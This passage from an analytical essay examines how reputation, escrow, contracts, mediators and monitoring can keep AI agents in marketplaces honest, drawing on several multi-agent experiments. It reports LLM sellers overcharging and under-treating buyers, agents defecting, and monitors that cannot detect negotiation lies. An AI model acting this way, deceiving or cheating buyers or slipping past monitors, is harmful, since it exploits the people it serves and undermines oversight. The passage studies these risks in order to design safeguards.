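| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

RepuNet also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 10 to 95 percent with a Qwen model and from 25 to 95 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If all the GPT-4o mini agents played equally often, the 9 percent figure means that even the altruistic agents cooperated at most 18 percent of the time without RepuNet, and that the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86 percent of the time with it. RepuNet therefore affected the agents' behavior much more than their personas did.

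Hu and colleagues respond that RepuNet succeeds because its agents have persistent identities and stable configurations and face no adversaries. That is true, but they also have frozen weights and memories stored outside the model, and presumably feel exclusion no more than other agents do. So reputation can apparently influence agents that lack some of the eight conditions.

It is less clear how much of the effect came from the records. The personas were human, such as a 53-year-old Irishman, so the models may have been imitating people who care what others think. Regularly asking an agent how others see it could encourage cooperation by itself, and so could letting agents drop bad partners. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so a market that relied on agents to report misconduct might collect too few complaints.

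### Reputation against its alternatives

Tewolde and colleagues, whose agents responded only weakly to reputation, also tested other ways of sustaining cooperation. Four of their six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and the other two ran on Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was told to maximise its own points. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game about investing and sharing the returns, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers can gain by undercutting the other.

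Each round of the repeated and reputation games notionally had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. One of the two reputation versions also showed how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, which can help distinguish a cheat from someone punishing a cheat.

A mediator is a third party that makes moves for any player who delegates to it, according to a plan that everyone can read. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract makes payments depend on the players' moves. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract requires a lone defector to pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The agents designed the mediators and contracts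 themselves and voted on which one to use.

The table gives average payoffs across the four games, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, much as they would if operators replaced their less profitable agents.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
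| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms, but its score after the better earners had spread is missing. Repeated play rose from 0.59 to 0.99 at that stage, and we don't know whether reputation would have risen as much. The two reputation scores also have wide margins, of about 0.14 and 0.10, so the extra information may not have done harm. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated less when shown a longer history, which suggests that these models had trouble using records.

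The difference from RepuNet probably has several causes. RepuNet's agents had human personas, half of them altruistic, and could choose their partners. The agents in the comparison were all self-interested and were matched at random. Real buyers choose their sellers, so random matching probably understates what reputation can do in a market.

Contracts had drawbacks too. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under them, more than it would get from universal cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude could be overly nice. An agent that agrees to bad terms can lose money even when everyone honours the contract.

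None of these agents could change its name, model or prompt, so reconfiguration can't explain why reputation did badly. Reputation would probably be even weaker in an open market where agents could easily change names. But contracts also benefited from conditions that a market wouldn't provide, since the software tracked every move and enforced every payment.

### What escrow and contracts need to know

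With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the buyer or a judge accepts the work. Suppose poor work saves the seller an amount $s$ on an order with price $P$, and the seller has also deposited a stake $K$. The judge rejects poor work with probability $p$ and good work with probability $f$. A rejected seller loses both the payment and the stake. Honest work pays at least as well as poor work if

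$$(p-f)(P+K) \geq s$$

The seller's type doesn't appear in this condition, so a buyer could use escrow with an agent that was reconfigured a minute ago. But no stake is large enough to deter cheating if the judge can't tell good work from bad at all. On a 50,000-dollar order where poor work saves the seller 20,000 dollars, a judge who catches 90 percent of poor work and never rejects good work can deter cheating without any stake. If the judge catches only 10 percent and wrongly rejects 2 percent of good work, the seller must stake 200,000 dollars, and an honest seller loses an average of 5,000 dollars per order to wrongful rejections.

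The marketplace also needs a rough estimate of $s$, which includes anything the seller can gain outside the deal. A seller that could secretly sell the customer database for 300,000 dollars needs a much larger stake than one with no buyer for it, so knowing something about the operator still helps. The seller, in turn, needs protection from a buyer who rejects good work and keeps a copy.

*SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) describes an escrow system for jobs that pass through several agents, such as preparing an international invoice. If a payment service or auditor rejects the finished invoice, at least three other agents redo the disputed steps from signed copies of the original inputs. The agent whose step was wrong forfeits between 8 and 25 times its fee for that step. An agent can decline work outside its competence without losing its stake.

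Zhao reports that the system completed 98.3 percent of jobs in a test with a live language model, compared with 45.6 percent when the choice of agents was fixed. These results come from the system's own designer, and parts of the test were simulated. Even this system chooses agents by their past performance, gives old results less weight, and reserves 3 to 10 percent of choices for agents with few past jobs. It uses escrow alongside reputation because a buyer whose invoice fails would have preferred a competent agent to a refund.

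Contracts require similar proof that someone broke the terms, and also a party with money to pay. A mediator doesn't need to know a player's type, because it makes the move itself. But it can only make moves that a third party can carry out, such as releasing a payment or submitting a bid, and not ones like cleaning a database on the seller's behalf.

### What monitoring can catch

A hard limit, such as payment software that blocks spending above 100 dollars, works whether or not the agent is honest, but it also stops an honest agent from placing a larger order. Live monitoring is more flexible, though it needs a definition of misconduct and enough information to recognise it. A monitor could stop an agent from emailing a customer's password to a stranger, but it could not easily detect that an agent is lying when it says "another venue has offered us 20 percent less".

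Monitoring also works better with information about an agent's type. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of its alarms are genuine, so shutting down every flagged agent would mostly punish honest ones. If agents with a certain record take one harmful action in 100, half of the alarms they trigger are genuine. A marketplace could use records to decide which agents to stop immediately and which to check first.

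Hu and colleagues argue that monitoring agents raises fewer privacy concerns than monitoring people, because it checks compliance rather than the content of human interactions. That may be true when the monitor is checking a spending limit, but a monitor can't catch deception in a negotiation without reading what the agent writes on its user's behalf.

Someone also has to choose the escrow holder, the mediator and the company that runs the monitor, and will probably look at how each has behaved before. These substitutes still depend on reputation, but they let buyers rely on the records of a few long-lived institutions instead of the records of thousands of agents that may change overnight.

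### Poor work that nobody can prove

A seller might charge $50,000 to clean a database manually when a $10,000 automatic process would have been enough. The buyer gets a clean database and releases the money from escrow. Economists call services like this credence goods because the buyer can't judge, even afterwards, what it needed. Car repairs and medical treatment are common examples.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the seller could tell which. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved both kinds of problem, while the cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small kind. A seller could give too little treatment, give too much,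 or charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. Buyers who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

In single-round markets, buyers mostly stayed out unless sellers were liable, meaning they had to solve the buyer's problem. Liability brought every buyer into the market and ended under-treatment, but sellers given no goal, or told to maximise their own payoff, still overcharged when they could. Erlei and Meub note that fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove, so real liability rules may protect buyers less than the simulated one did. In other markets lasting 16 rounds, letting buyers see which treatment they had received helped little.

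In those longer markets, some buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With no limits on what sellers could do, recognition raised buyers' combined income from 103 to 184 when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered it from 160 to 55 when sellers were self-interested. The buyers would have earned 102 by staying out. They paid attention mainly to price and kept returning to cheap sellers, although they could tell from their payoffs when a problem had gone unsolved. Each buyer knew only its own history, so the experiment doesn't show how buyers would have used public ratings.

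The seller's prompt mattered most. When sellers were prompted to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total payoff, under-treatment almost disappeared and the market's total earnings were 340 to 350 out of a possible 384. Buyers therefore still need to know what sort of seller they face when nobody can prove poor service.

Pooled records can help because they combine evidence too weak to settle any single dispute. Suppose careful cleaning leaves 1 percent of addresses wrong and careless cleaning leaves 3 percent. A buyer who posts 100 letters will get three or more back about 8 percent of the time even after careful work, so three returned letters wouldn't justify taking a seller's stake. But if 50 buyers each post 100 letters, careful work should produce about 50 returns and careless work about 150, a difference that is easy to detect. The comparison works only if the seller's standard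 of care stays about the same across those 50 jobs. It would also fail if every small edit reset the record, because too little evidence would accumulate.
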